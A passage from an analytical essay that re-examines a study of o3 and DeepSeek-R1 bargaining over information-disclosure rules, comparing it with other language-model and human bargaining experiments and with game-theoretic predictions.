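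Lin and colleagues had predicted 2/3 when the sender always proposes and 1/3 when the roles alternate. They report that these predictions had a correlation of 0.937 with o3's results (p = 0.003) and 0.934 with DeepSeek-R1's. They take this as evidence that long-term persuasion works like bargaining and that most of the sender's power comes from the right to propose.

The results with a fixed proposer match the theory closely. A sender who made every offer took nearly everything, even though the receiver could refuse several times. The results with alternating roles are harder to interpret.

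### What a correlation of 0.937 can show

The correlation is calculated from only six averages, three for each arrangement of roles, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.52 to 0.99. This interval doesn't account for the possibility that the three stories are not independent tests of the theory.

A correlation also doesn't measure how close the results are to the predicted values. If the final proposer had averaged 0.60 in all three alternating settings and 0.66 in all three fixed ones, the correlation with the predictions would be 1, although 0.60 is far from the predicted 1/3. Because the predictions take only two values, the correlation would still be 0.937 if the prediction of 1/3 were 1/2 instead. The correlation shows that the final proposer earned less when the roles alternated, but not that it earned what the theory predicts.

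The columns of the table also differ both in whether roles alternate and in who goes first. The sender always goes first in the fixed settings, while a coin flip decides in the alternating ones. The receiver therefore makes the opening offer in some of the alternating runs, and since it can't get more than 1/3, this alone lowers the average. Isolating the effect of alternating roles would have required fixed roles with a coin flip, or alternating roles with the sender always first.

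### A compromise or a coin flip?

If o3 ignored the later rounds and treated each opening offer as the only one, a sender who won the coin flip would get 2/3 and a receiver who won it would get 1/3, as in the one-round game. With six runs of each kind, the final proposer would average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

The alternating-offer solution gives a different pattern. With the ten-round cap in the prompt, a sender who makes the first offer should get 0.367, and a receiver who makes the first offer should get 0.229. Without the cap, the sender's figure stays at 0.367 and the receiver's rises to 0.333.

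| | Average payoff of final proposer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer treated as the only one | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Alternating offers, ten-round cap | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Alternating offers, no cap | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| o3, pure mathematics | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| o3, grading students | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| o3, selling products | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The standard deviations are more informative than the averages. Twelve payoffs between 1/3 and 2/3 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.174, which occurs only when six are at 1/3 and six are at 2/3. A standard deviation of 0.17 therefore makes it unlikely that the deals clustered around any compromise. In the grading story, five runs at 2/3 and seven at 1/3 would give the reported average and standard deviation.

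The timing of the deals fits too. Lin and colleagues report the average round in which the players agreed, and their figures imply that 33 of the 36 alternating runs ended in the first round. The alternating-offer solution also predicts immediate agreement, but on a different deal.

Six of the one-round disclosure settings also begin with a coin flip, so they can be compared with the three alternating ones. If the chance to make a counter-offer mattered to o3, the final proposer should have earned clearly less in the alternating settings. The final proposer averaged 0.45 in the six one-round settings and 0.44 in the three alternating ones.

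The product story fits this explanation poorly. Its figures match one run at 2/3 and eleven at 1/3, but a fair coin would favour the sender at most once in twelve flips only about 0.3% of the time. The averages in the one-round settings also imply that the sender got 2/3 less often than expected from a fair coin, in about 27 of 72 runs rather than 36. Perhaps some senders who won the flip offered much more disclosure than they had to. A general reluctance to mislead customers can't be the reason, because a seller who always proposed got 0.66.

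The coin-flip explanation is therefore a hypothesis that fits two of the three stories well. Lin and colleagues say their terminal logs are public, so readers could test the hypothesis by checking who opened each run and what rate the players agreed on.

The paper's own summary of the results suggests the opposite. It reports that the final proposer's payoff was around 0.33 in "10 out of 12" runs, with two outliers at 0.66. These payoffs would average 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.13, which is close to the 0.40 and 0.12 that o3 produced in the corresponding money setting but doesn't match the 0.49 and 0.17 of the mathematical disclosure setting. That sentence probably describes the division of money, where no sender or receiver was involved.

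### A receiver that accepts almost nothing

Lin and colleagues print one complete run of the mathematical disclosure setting with alternating roles. The sender won the coin flip. It calculated the obedience limit and committed to a misreport rate of 0.499, just below that limit, expecting to earn 0.666.

The receiver calculated its belief after each signal, found that following the signals would earn it slightly more than nothing, and accepted the offer. Its payoff was about 0.0007 per decision. Refusing would have been worth about 0.300, roughly 450 times as much, because the receiver had a 0.9 chance of making the next offer and could then have demanded full disclosure.

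Neither player mentions a later round in its printed analysis. The receiver compared ways of responding to the signals under the sender's rule and picked the best, which is the right method for ordinary persuasion, but it didn't compare the offer with what it could propose itself. A single run can't show how often this happened, but a receiver that reasons this way will accept any obedient rule.

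The answer format may have contributed. The receiver enters two numbers, the probability of acting after each of the two signals, instead of explicitly accepting or rejecting the offer. In the printed run, entering 0 and 1 accepts the offer, and entering 0 and 0 refuses it. A model that treats this as a request for its best response to the announced rule will accept without evaluating refusal. The instruction to prefer any improvement, however small, also favors acceptance. An experimenter could check this by first having the receiver choose between ending the talks on these terms and making a counter-offer.

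If the coin-flip explanation is right, senders also accepted too readily. With the ten-round cap, a sender who accepts a first-round demand for full disclosure gets 1/3, but refusing is worth 0.438 because the sender makes the tenth and last offer. The sender loses less from this mistake than the receiver does, and full disclosure looks like an equal split, which may make it easier to accept.

### The same model haggles over money

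Results in the money settings suggest that o3 could look ahead. This table gives the final proposer's average payoff when a coin flip chose the first proposer.

| Story | Sum of 1, alternating roles | Hiring payoffs, alternating roles | Hiring payoffs, fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Splitting coins | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Making a deal, seller as proposer | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
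| Making a deal, buyer as proposer | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the roles alternate, so comparing them shows the effect of alternation. Swapping roles after a rejection roughly halved what the final proposer could get. The 0.26 average counts three runs without a deal as 0, and the other nine runs averaged 0.35. Responders also rejected offers in the settings with the hiring payoffs, where the average round of agreement ranged from 1.4 to 2.3, whereas receivers in the disclosure settings hardly ever let the talks reach a second round.

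When dividing a sum of 1, o3's final proposers kept less than 0.4 on average, below the 1/2 that Lin and colleagues list as the solution. Nearly all of these deals came in the first round. A ten-round cap could explain the low share. If these talks had the same cap and the same 0.1 risk of stopping as the printed disclosure run, working backwards from the tenth round gives the opening proposer 0.343, because the other side makes the last offer. Rubinstein's formula for unlimited talks gives 0.526.

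In the coin story, ten runs at 0.343 and two at 0.526 would give the reported average of 0.37 and standard deviation of 0.07. Similar mixtures reproduce the other three averages and standard deviations in that column. o3 therefore probably worked backwards from the last round in most of these runs and was marked down in the screening for an answer better than the listed one.

The second column has a different problem, which is that Rubinstein's formula doesn't account for the rule that a proposer can't take less than half of the total. The formula gives the final proposer (2/3)/1.9 = 0.351, close to the 0.35 in the typical deal, but the rule creates a second equilibrium when there is no limit on rounds. If Ann is sure to get the whole 2/3 whenever she proposes, waiting for her turn is worth 0.6 to her, and Bob can't offer her more than 1/3 on his. She therefore refuses all his offers, so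 he has nothing to wait for and accepts next to nothing from her. With a cap on rounds, this is the only equilibrium, and the player who makes the last offer gets everything.

The hiring example doesn't have this problem, because the employer can demand full disclosure but can't be forced to take more than half for itself when it proposes. The money game is a poor stand-in for the disclosure game once the roles alternate, because either side can take the whole 2/3 on its turn in the money game, but only the sender can in the disclosure game.

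### Equal shares or the receiver's favourite?

Even if the final proposer had earned 1/3 in every alternating run, the reason would be unclear, because full disclosure is both the equal split and the receiver's favourite rule.

The final proposer's payoff makes this even harder to see because the final proposer is sometimes the sender and sometimes the receiver. A payoff of 1/3 is the receiver's maximum, but it is the sender's minimum among obedient rules that always report strong candidates as strong. Lin and colleagues average the two together. It would be more informative to list the agreed misreport rate separately for runs the sender opened and runs the receiver opened.

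The version of the example in which a strong hire is worth 1.5 to the employer would distinguish between the two explanations, but none of the 87 settings uses it. The continuation probability is the same in every setting, so the experiment can't show whether o3's offers respond to it.

### Refusals when the players may meet again

The clearest sign of strategic refusal comes from the one-round money settings. Talks ended after one offer in all of these settings, which differed only in how the prompt described the future.

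| What the prompt said about the future | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| The players will never meet again | 192 of 192 (100%) |
| They may meet again in alternating roles | 183 of 192 (95%) |
| They may meet again in the same roles | 146 of 192 (76%) |

In o3's runs with no prospect of another meeting, responders accepted every offer, even though proposers kept almost everything. When the prompt mentioned possible future meetings in the same roles, about one run in four ended without agreement. These results fit the idea that responders who will never get to propose can improve their position only by refusing, while those who may propose later have less reason to refuse a poor offer now.

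Lin and colleagues treat repeated meetings in fixed roles as equivalent to a single meeting. That holds only if the players know which meeting will be the last, so o3's refusals aren't necessarily errors. The refusals still lower o3's score in the screening, because a failed run counts as a payoff of 0, while the listed solution gives the proposer everything.

This pattern did not carry over to disclosure. In the one-round disclosure settings, 35 of 36 runs ended in agreement when the players might meet again in the same roles, 35 of 36 when they might meet again in alternating roles, and 31 of 36 when they would never meet again. The comparison is imperfect because the sender always proposed when the players would never meet again, while in the other settings a coin flip chose the proposer and the receiver sometimes won. Some of the five failures in the settings without future meetings may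 have come from senders who chose a misreport rate of exactly 1/2, which leaves the receiver indifferent. Nothing here suggests that receivers rejected poor disclosure rules to get better ones later, which Lin and colleagues expect of a receiver who understands the sender's interests.

Later work gives reason to be careful with prompts about the future. *Coopshift* (2026) gave language models the same record of past play in seven games and told them either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. The likely future round raised cooperation in a game about sharing a common resource but lowered the models' claims in the traveller's dilemma, where high claims are the cooperative choice. The effect also depended on the model's stage of training. In *CoopEval* (2026), reputation mechanisms worked better in a prisoner's dilemma when another round was less likely,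 the opposite of what theory predicts. So o3's refusals over money may reflect strategic reasoning, but the same sentence could have a different effect in another game or on another model.

### Would newer models play differently?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The most similar study from 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, is about supply contracts.

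The choice of model seems to matter. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games, but in cooperation games their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose over successive generations of Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 56.8%.

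The models also differed in how they treated a known last round, which matters because this protocol has a ten-round cap. In ten-round games, Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. A model that changes its behaviour in the last round may be more likely to reason backwards from that round when bargaining, though these games involved no offers.

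Newer bargaining agents don't seem to accept whatever the first offer leaves them. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) estimated the smallest share that opponents would accept in language-based bargaining over a pot of money. Against a player with a discount factor of 0.95, the median opponent required at least 28% of the pot if its own discount factor was 0.8, and just over half if it was 1. Rubinstein's formula for unlimited talks gives these responders 17% in the first case and the whole pot in the second. More patient opponents did demand more, but the difference was much smaller than the formula predicts. Even the impatient ones would have refused the kind of offer that o3's receiver accepted.

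## Do other simulated bargainers, and people, behave as the theory predicts?

Other simulated bargainers and people mostly respond to patience, the order of offers and the default in the direction the theory predicts, but often more or less strongly than predicted. People also reject unequal deals that the theory predicts they will accept. Apart from Lin and colleagues' experiment with 87 settings, the studies each test only part of the protocol, because they either have bargainers divide money or have a sender try to persuade a receiver.

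### Patience and the choice of model

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, language models held 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. In the main version, the seller makes goods for 30 each and the buyer resells them for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller doesn't. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal. Each side's prompt includes both discount factors.

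In equilibrium, the more patient side gets most of the profit. The models moved in that direction but stayed closer to an even split.

| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Same model on both sides | Top models from different vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |

The order of offers hardly mattered. Buyers got 54.1% when they went first and 52.8% when they went second. With the experiment's discount factors, Rubinstein's formula would give buyers an average of about 8 percentage points more for going first if both sides knew the demand.

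Which company made the model mattered far more. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The gap between OpenAI and Qwen is about as large as the effect of swapping which side was impatient. Rubinstein's theory can't explain this gap, because the prompts gave every pair the same payoffs and discount factors. The companies stayed in the same order when the models could exchange only numbers, and when the prompts left out discounting.

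The four factors in the paper's analysis together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. The paper attributes 90% of that explained variation to patience, but the analysis did not include the vendor.

A model's results against itself can also be misleading. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91% of the profit from Qwen3-Max sellers, but weak selling explains much of that, since Qwen3-Max sellers kept only 27% against buyers from OpenAI and Google. o3's results on disclosure call for the same caution because o3 played both the sender and the receiver. Another vendor's model might have refused the rules that o3's receivers accepted.

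A firm can also tell its agent to act more patient than the firm really is. When each round of delay reduced sellers' payoffs by 30%, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt gave a discount factor of 0.9 instead of the true 0.7. This works like a commitment because the other side bargains with the agent, not the firm. For buyers, the best setting varied by model.

The weakest models sometimes accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. Among the three lowest-tier models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for at least one side, compared with none among the three strongest. In the hiring example, this would be like an employer agreeing to follow reports with a misreport rate above 1/2.

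The experiment tests patience and the order of offers but leaves out chance breakdowns, and its default is always zero. The buyer has private information, but the two sides bargain over goods and money, not over how the buyer will report what it knows.

### Who makes the last offer

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of offers had a much larger effect when the length of the talks was limited. A seller with a known cost and a buyer with a known value exchange price offers in two, four or six messages. The last message can only accept or reject, so the side that starts also makes the last offer. There is no penalty for delay, and the talks never stop by chance. If both sides know the cost and the value, backward induction therefore gives the starter the entire gain from trade at all three lengths.

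The table shows the seller's average share in the deals that two copies of a model reached with full information.

| Model and length | Seller starts | Buyer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction, any length | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | 98.7% | 17.4% |

With two messages, the bargaining is an ultimatum game, and GPT-5.1 played it almost exactly as the theory predicts. With six messages, the starter got less, even though it could still make the last offer. In 57% of GPT-5.1's six-message talks with full information, the starter made this last offer in the fifth message, and about three quarters of those offers demanded more than the starter's previous one.

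Most of the other models also reached more equal deals in longer talks. On a scale where an even split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0, Claude Opus 5.5's deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. This matters for the ten-round cap in Lin and colleagues' protocol. The cap should favour whoever makes the tenth offer, but models that don't reason backwards from the last round may settle closer to the solution for talks with no cap.

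The experiment also varied how much the bargainers knew about each other's payoffs. When they knew only their own value or cost and whether a profitable deal existed, GPT-5.1 sellers got 68.8% if they started a two-message talk and 27.4% if they responded. When both sides knew everything, the sellers got 97.3% and 0.4%, respectively. A proposer can take nearly everything only if it knows how little the responder will accept.

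When only one side knew both payoffs, an informed responder could still end up with less than the uninformed starter. This fits Lin and colleagues' view that the right to propose can matter more than information, although the information here was about the other side's payoffs, not the facts behind a decision. Erdogan and colleagues also decided what each model would know, so the models never bargained over disclosure.

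### Price haggling and training

The model o3 rarely made counter-offers when it bargained over disclosure, but it haggles over prices. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods between five models, including o3. Each side knew only its own price limit. The seller posted a price, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds.

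o3 got the largest share of the gains in both roles, 47% as buyer and 77% as seller. As a seller it opened at about three times its cost on average and then made large concessions. Its talks lasted between six and seven rounds. The prompt included advice to open aggressively and concede gradually, so the experiment doesn't show that o3 would haggle like this without being told to. It does suggest that o3's quick acceptance of one-sided disclosure rules had more to do with how that task was presented than with an inability to hold out.

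The seller got 68% of the gains when o3 negotiated with itself, but only 52% when DeepSeek-V3 did, so the advantage of posting the first price depends on the model as well as the protocol. Since the seller always went first, the experiment can't separate the effect of going first from the effect of being the seller. The experiment also has no discounting and no payoff from failed talks.

Training changed how willing a model was to refuse. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled their share of the gains in most cases, but made the larger model much more selective. When it was selling to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97% to 49% of the cases where a deal was possible. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good results, then raised the deal rate to 99%, and the model's share of the gains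 fell back to about where it had started.

The reward explains why the two stages had opposite effects. The model earned points for its share of a profitable deal, but none for either walking away or accepting a loss. A receiver trained with this reward could learn to accept almost any disclosure rule that leaves it slightly better off than the default.

Earlier work on learning agents addressed the receiver's possible refusal by constraining the sender. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained a sender and a receiver together by trial and error. Its method, the signalling gradient, adjusts the sender's reporting rule according to how different signals would change the receiver's actions and, through them, the sender's payoff. The stricter obedience condition kept the sender from leaving the receiver with almost nothing by requiring a minimum gain for the receiver.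 But the researchers set that minimum, so the method could not show how much a receiver would hold out for in negotiation.

### Does the receiver judge the reports correctly?

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to persuade in ordinary language. One model argues for a claim, and another gives its opinion of the claim on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 shifted a small Llama model's opinion by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. It shifted a Mistral model's opinion by 1.48 points with one message. Training raised a very small model's three-round effect on the Llama model from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

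These consistent gains suggest that the receivers trusted the sender too much. A receiver that updates by Bayes's rule can't expect to move in the sender's direction on average, because its posteriors must average to its prior. (An opinion on a seven-point scale isn't exactly a probability, so this is only a rough test.)

In the training runs, Cheng and You showed the sender the true state before it wrote its message and did not restrict what it could say. That makes the task closer to cheap talk than to a disclosure commitment. The receiver did not change during training, so it could not learn to demand better information.

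Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, looked more closely at how models update their beliefs. They gave models evidence in three rounds, taken from historical trials at London's Old Bailey court, and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Large models came moderately close to the Bayesian answers without instructions on how to update, while small models were less accurate.

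They also asked models to imitate known human biases, including some that a model by the economist David Grether describes with two exponents:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

When α = β = 1, this is Bayes's rule. If β is below 1, the receiver underreacts to new evidence, and if α is below 1, it underweights its prior.

Such errors would change the deal in the hiring example. A "strong" report has a likelihood ratio of 1/η, and the prior odds that a candidate is strong are 1/2. The employer hires if its posterior odds are at least 1, so η can be at most 2^(−α/β).

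| Employer | α | β | Highest η it will follow | Its actual payoff at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reacts too little to reports | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Neglects the prior | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.138 |

A professor who makes the only offer and knows how the employer updates will choose the rate in the fourth column. An employer that reacts too little to reports therefore gets a quarter of the total without bargaining, because it is hard to convince. An employer that neglects the prior does worse than if it ignored the professor.

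When a receiver refuses a rate of 0.4, an experimenter therefore can't be sure whether it is holding out for a better offer or has misjudged the reports. Asking the receiver what it believes after each report would help distinguish the two. Cheng and colleagues measured such beliefs, but their receivers had no say in what evidence they saw.

### When people refuse unequal deals

People divided the gains more evenly than small language models did in a simulated house sale. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared existing data on human negotiators with four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, each of which negotiated with itself 100 times.

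The median human price was $230,000, halfway between the limits, whether people could talk or only exchange offers. For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, the median was $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain. The other two models had medians of $226,300 and $228,500 when they could talk.

In six more scenarios, Shah and colleagues varied each side's time pressure and its alternatives to a deal. These changes mostly didn't affect the models' prices. GPT-4o mini had a median price of $225,000 in all six when the prompt included details about the house, while o4-mini's median was $235,000, the buyer's maximum, in the scenario where the buyer was in the stronger position. Under the outside option principle, bargainers should ignore some alternatives, but that can't explain why a buyer in the stronger position would pay its maximum. The human data cover only the original sale, so they don't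 show whether people would have adapted better.

A price halfway between the limits fits both Rubinstein's solution for equally patient players and a preference for equal shares. Unequal offers distinguish the two explanations better. Since Werner Güth and colleagues' 1982 experiment on the ultimatum game, researchers have repeatedly found that people refuse small shares even when this leaves them with nothing.

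People also refuse unequal offers when a refusal only risks ending the talks. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017), 240 students bargained in groups of three over 100 tokens. In each round, the computer picked one player at random to propose a division. If the proposal failed, the talks broke down with probability 1/3, in which case each player received a fixed default payoff. Half of the sessions required all three players to agree, and these are the closest to talks between two sides.

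Suppose each player has a default of 20 tokens, so that a deal is worth 40 tokens more than no deal. By refusing, a responder can expect its default plus two thirds of an equal share of that gain:

20 + 2/3 × 40/3 = 28.9 tokens

The proposer should therefore offer 28.9 to each of the others and keep 42.2. The three most common proposals all offered more than this but often failed.

| Proposer's share | Each responder's share | How often the proposal passed |
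|---|---|---|
| 34 | 33 | 85% |
| 36 | 32 | 57% |
| 40 | 30 | 38% |

Both responders had to agree, so each probably accepted the last proposal about 62% of the time, assuming they decided independently. Refusing was often a financial mistake. Miller and colleagues calculate that a responder could expect only 26.4 tokens after refusing, given how often proposals failed.

The proposal with 36 tokens gave the proposer 16 more than the default and each responder 12 more. In the hiring example, a misreport rate of about 0.07 divides the gains in the same ratio. The professor's predicted opening offer of 0.05 is only slightly more equal, so some human employers might refuse it too. In theory, that offer leaves the employer indifferent between accepting and waiting, so even a slight dislike of inequality would lead the employer to refuse.

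The same experiment also gave the three players unequal defaults of 0, 20 and 40 tokens in one version, and 0, 0 and 60 in another. As predicted, when everyone had to agree, the player with the highest default received the best offers and earned the most. This supports the idea that a higher default strengthens a player's bargaining position.

Unequal defaults also made agreement less likely. When everyone had to agree, 46% of first proposals passed with equal defaults, 30% with defaults of 0, 20 and 40, and 38% with defaults of 0, 0 and 60, whereas the theory predicts that the first proposal always passes. If later proposals passed at the same rates, 72%, 56% and 65% of the talks, respectively, would end in a deal.

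One possible reason is that unequal defaults make it less clear what is fair. If three players split 100 tokens equally, a player with a default of 40 would be worse off than with no deal. Equal gains over the defaults would instead give the players about 13, 33 and 53 tokens. A professor with an alumni network and an employer without an alternative could disagree in the same way about what is fair.

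Miller and colleagues found that players with a default of 0 lost a substantial amount on average when they alone voted against a proposal. They connect this with two-person experiments that Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth described in 1989, in which people often turned down an offer and then proposed a deal that would have paid them less. A bargainer who cared only about money would never do this, so many of these refusals must have had some other motive.

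The students in Miller and colleagues' experiment divided tokens and had no private facts to disclose. A proposer was chosen at random each round, and the probability of breakdown was always 1/3. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the default, but not the effects of taking turns or changing the breakdown risk.

### How people handle a disclosure commitment

People also have difficulty using commitment when they have facts to report. In a laboratory experiment, Fréchette and colleagues tested their model, in which the sender may get to revise the promised rule after learning the state. They varied the probability that the sender had to keep the original rule.

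Senders and receivers both responded to commitment in the predicted direction. When nobody could verify the reports, senders promised to reveal much more than they revealed once they could revise the rule. Receivers relied more on the promised rule when it was more likely to bind. Stronger commitment made communication more informative when nobody could verify the reports, but less informative when senders could hide the truth but not lie.

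Some senders, however, behaved as if they had no commitment, which the paper calls commitment blindness. In the hiring example, a professor who did this would promise to call every candidate strong and get 0 instead of 2/3.

The same mistake leads to more disclosure when reports are verifiable. Without commitment, a sender does best to prove any good news it has, and a commitment-blind sender does this even when a binding rule would let it reveal less. The theory predicts that under full commitment, receivers learn as much from unverifiable reports as from verifiable ones, but receivers in the experiment learned more from verifiable reports. A general dislike of lying can't explain the whole pattern, because senders revealed less than predicted when commitment was strong and reports were unverifiable.

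This finding suggests that letting the employer propose could help in a way the theory leaves out. A commitment-blind professor may not see that a more honest rule would get candidates hired, and the employer could point this out by proposing a rule whose recommendations it would follow. The experiment doesn't show whether this would work, because its receivers could only react to the sender's choice.

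Senders did better in other experiments that Fréchette and colleagues review. In a simple design by Aristidou and colleagues, senders played close to equilibrium on average and gained more by designing information than by offering money. Nguyen let senders choose from a short list of reporting strategies and found that many chose the one that was best given how receivers behaved.

None of these results shows whether people would refuse a rule because it is one-sided. The closest persuasion experiment is by Au and Li (2018), who added reciprocity, the desire to reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment, to Bayesian persuasion. Senders chose the receiver's posterior beliefs directly instead of a reporting rule, so receivers didn't have to apply Bayes's rule, and a refusal couldn't be confused with a misjudgement. Fréchette and colleagues mention that Au and Li's results had inconsistencies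 with the standard theory, but don't describe what receivers did when a sender offered them very little.

A calculation shows how much such motives could matter. At η = 1/2, the employer gains nothing by following the reports, so punishing the professor costs it nothing. Suppose the employer dislikes falling behind and counts every unit by which the professor earns more as a loss of k units. The professor's payoff exceeds the employer's by 4η/3, so the employer follows the reports only if

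(1 − 2η)/3 ≥ k × 4η/3

which means that η can be at most 1/(2 + 4k). With k = 1/2, the limit is 1/4. A professor who makes the only offer would then have to give the employer a quarter of the total.

With alternating offers, players who care only about their own payoffs also reach a rate of 1/4 if the professor makes the first offer and δ is 0.5, but their rate changes with δ. In a single-offer game, if the employer refused offers only because it disliked falling behind the professor, the limit of 1/4 would not depend on how likely the two sides were to meet again.
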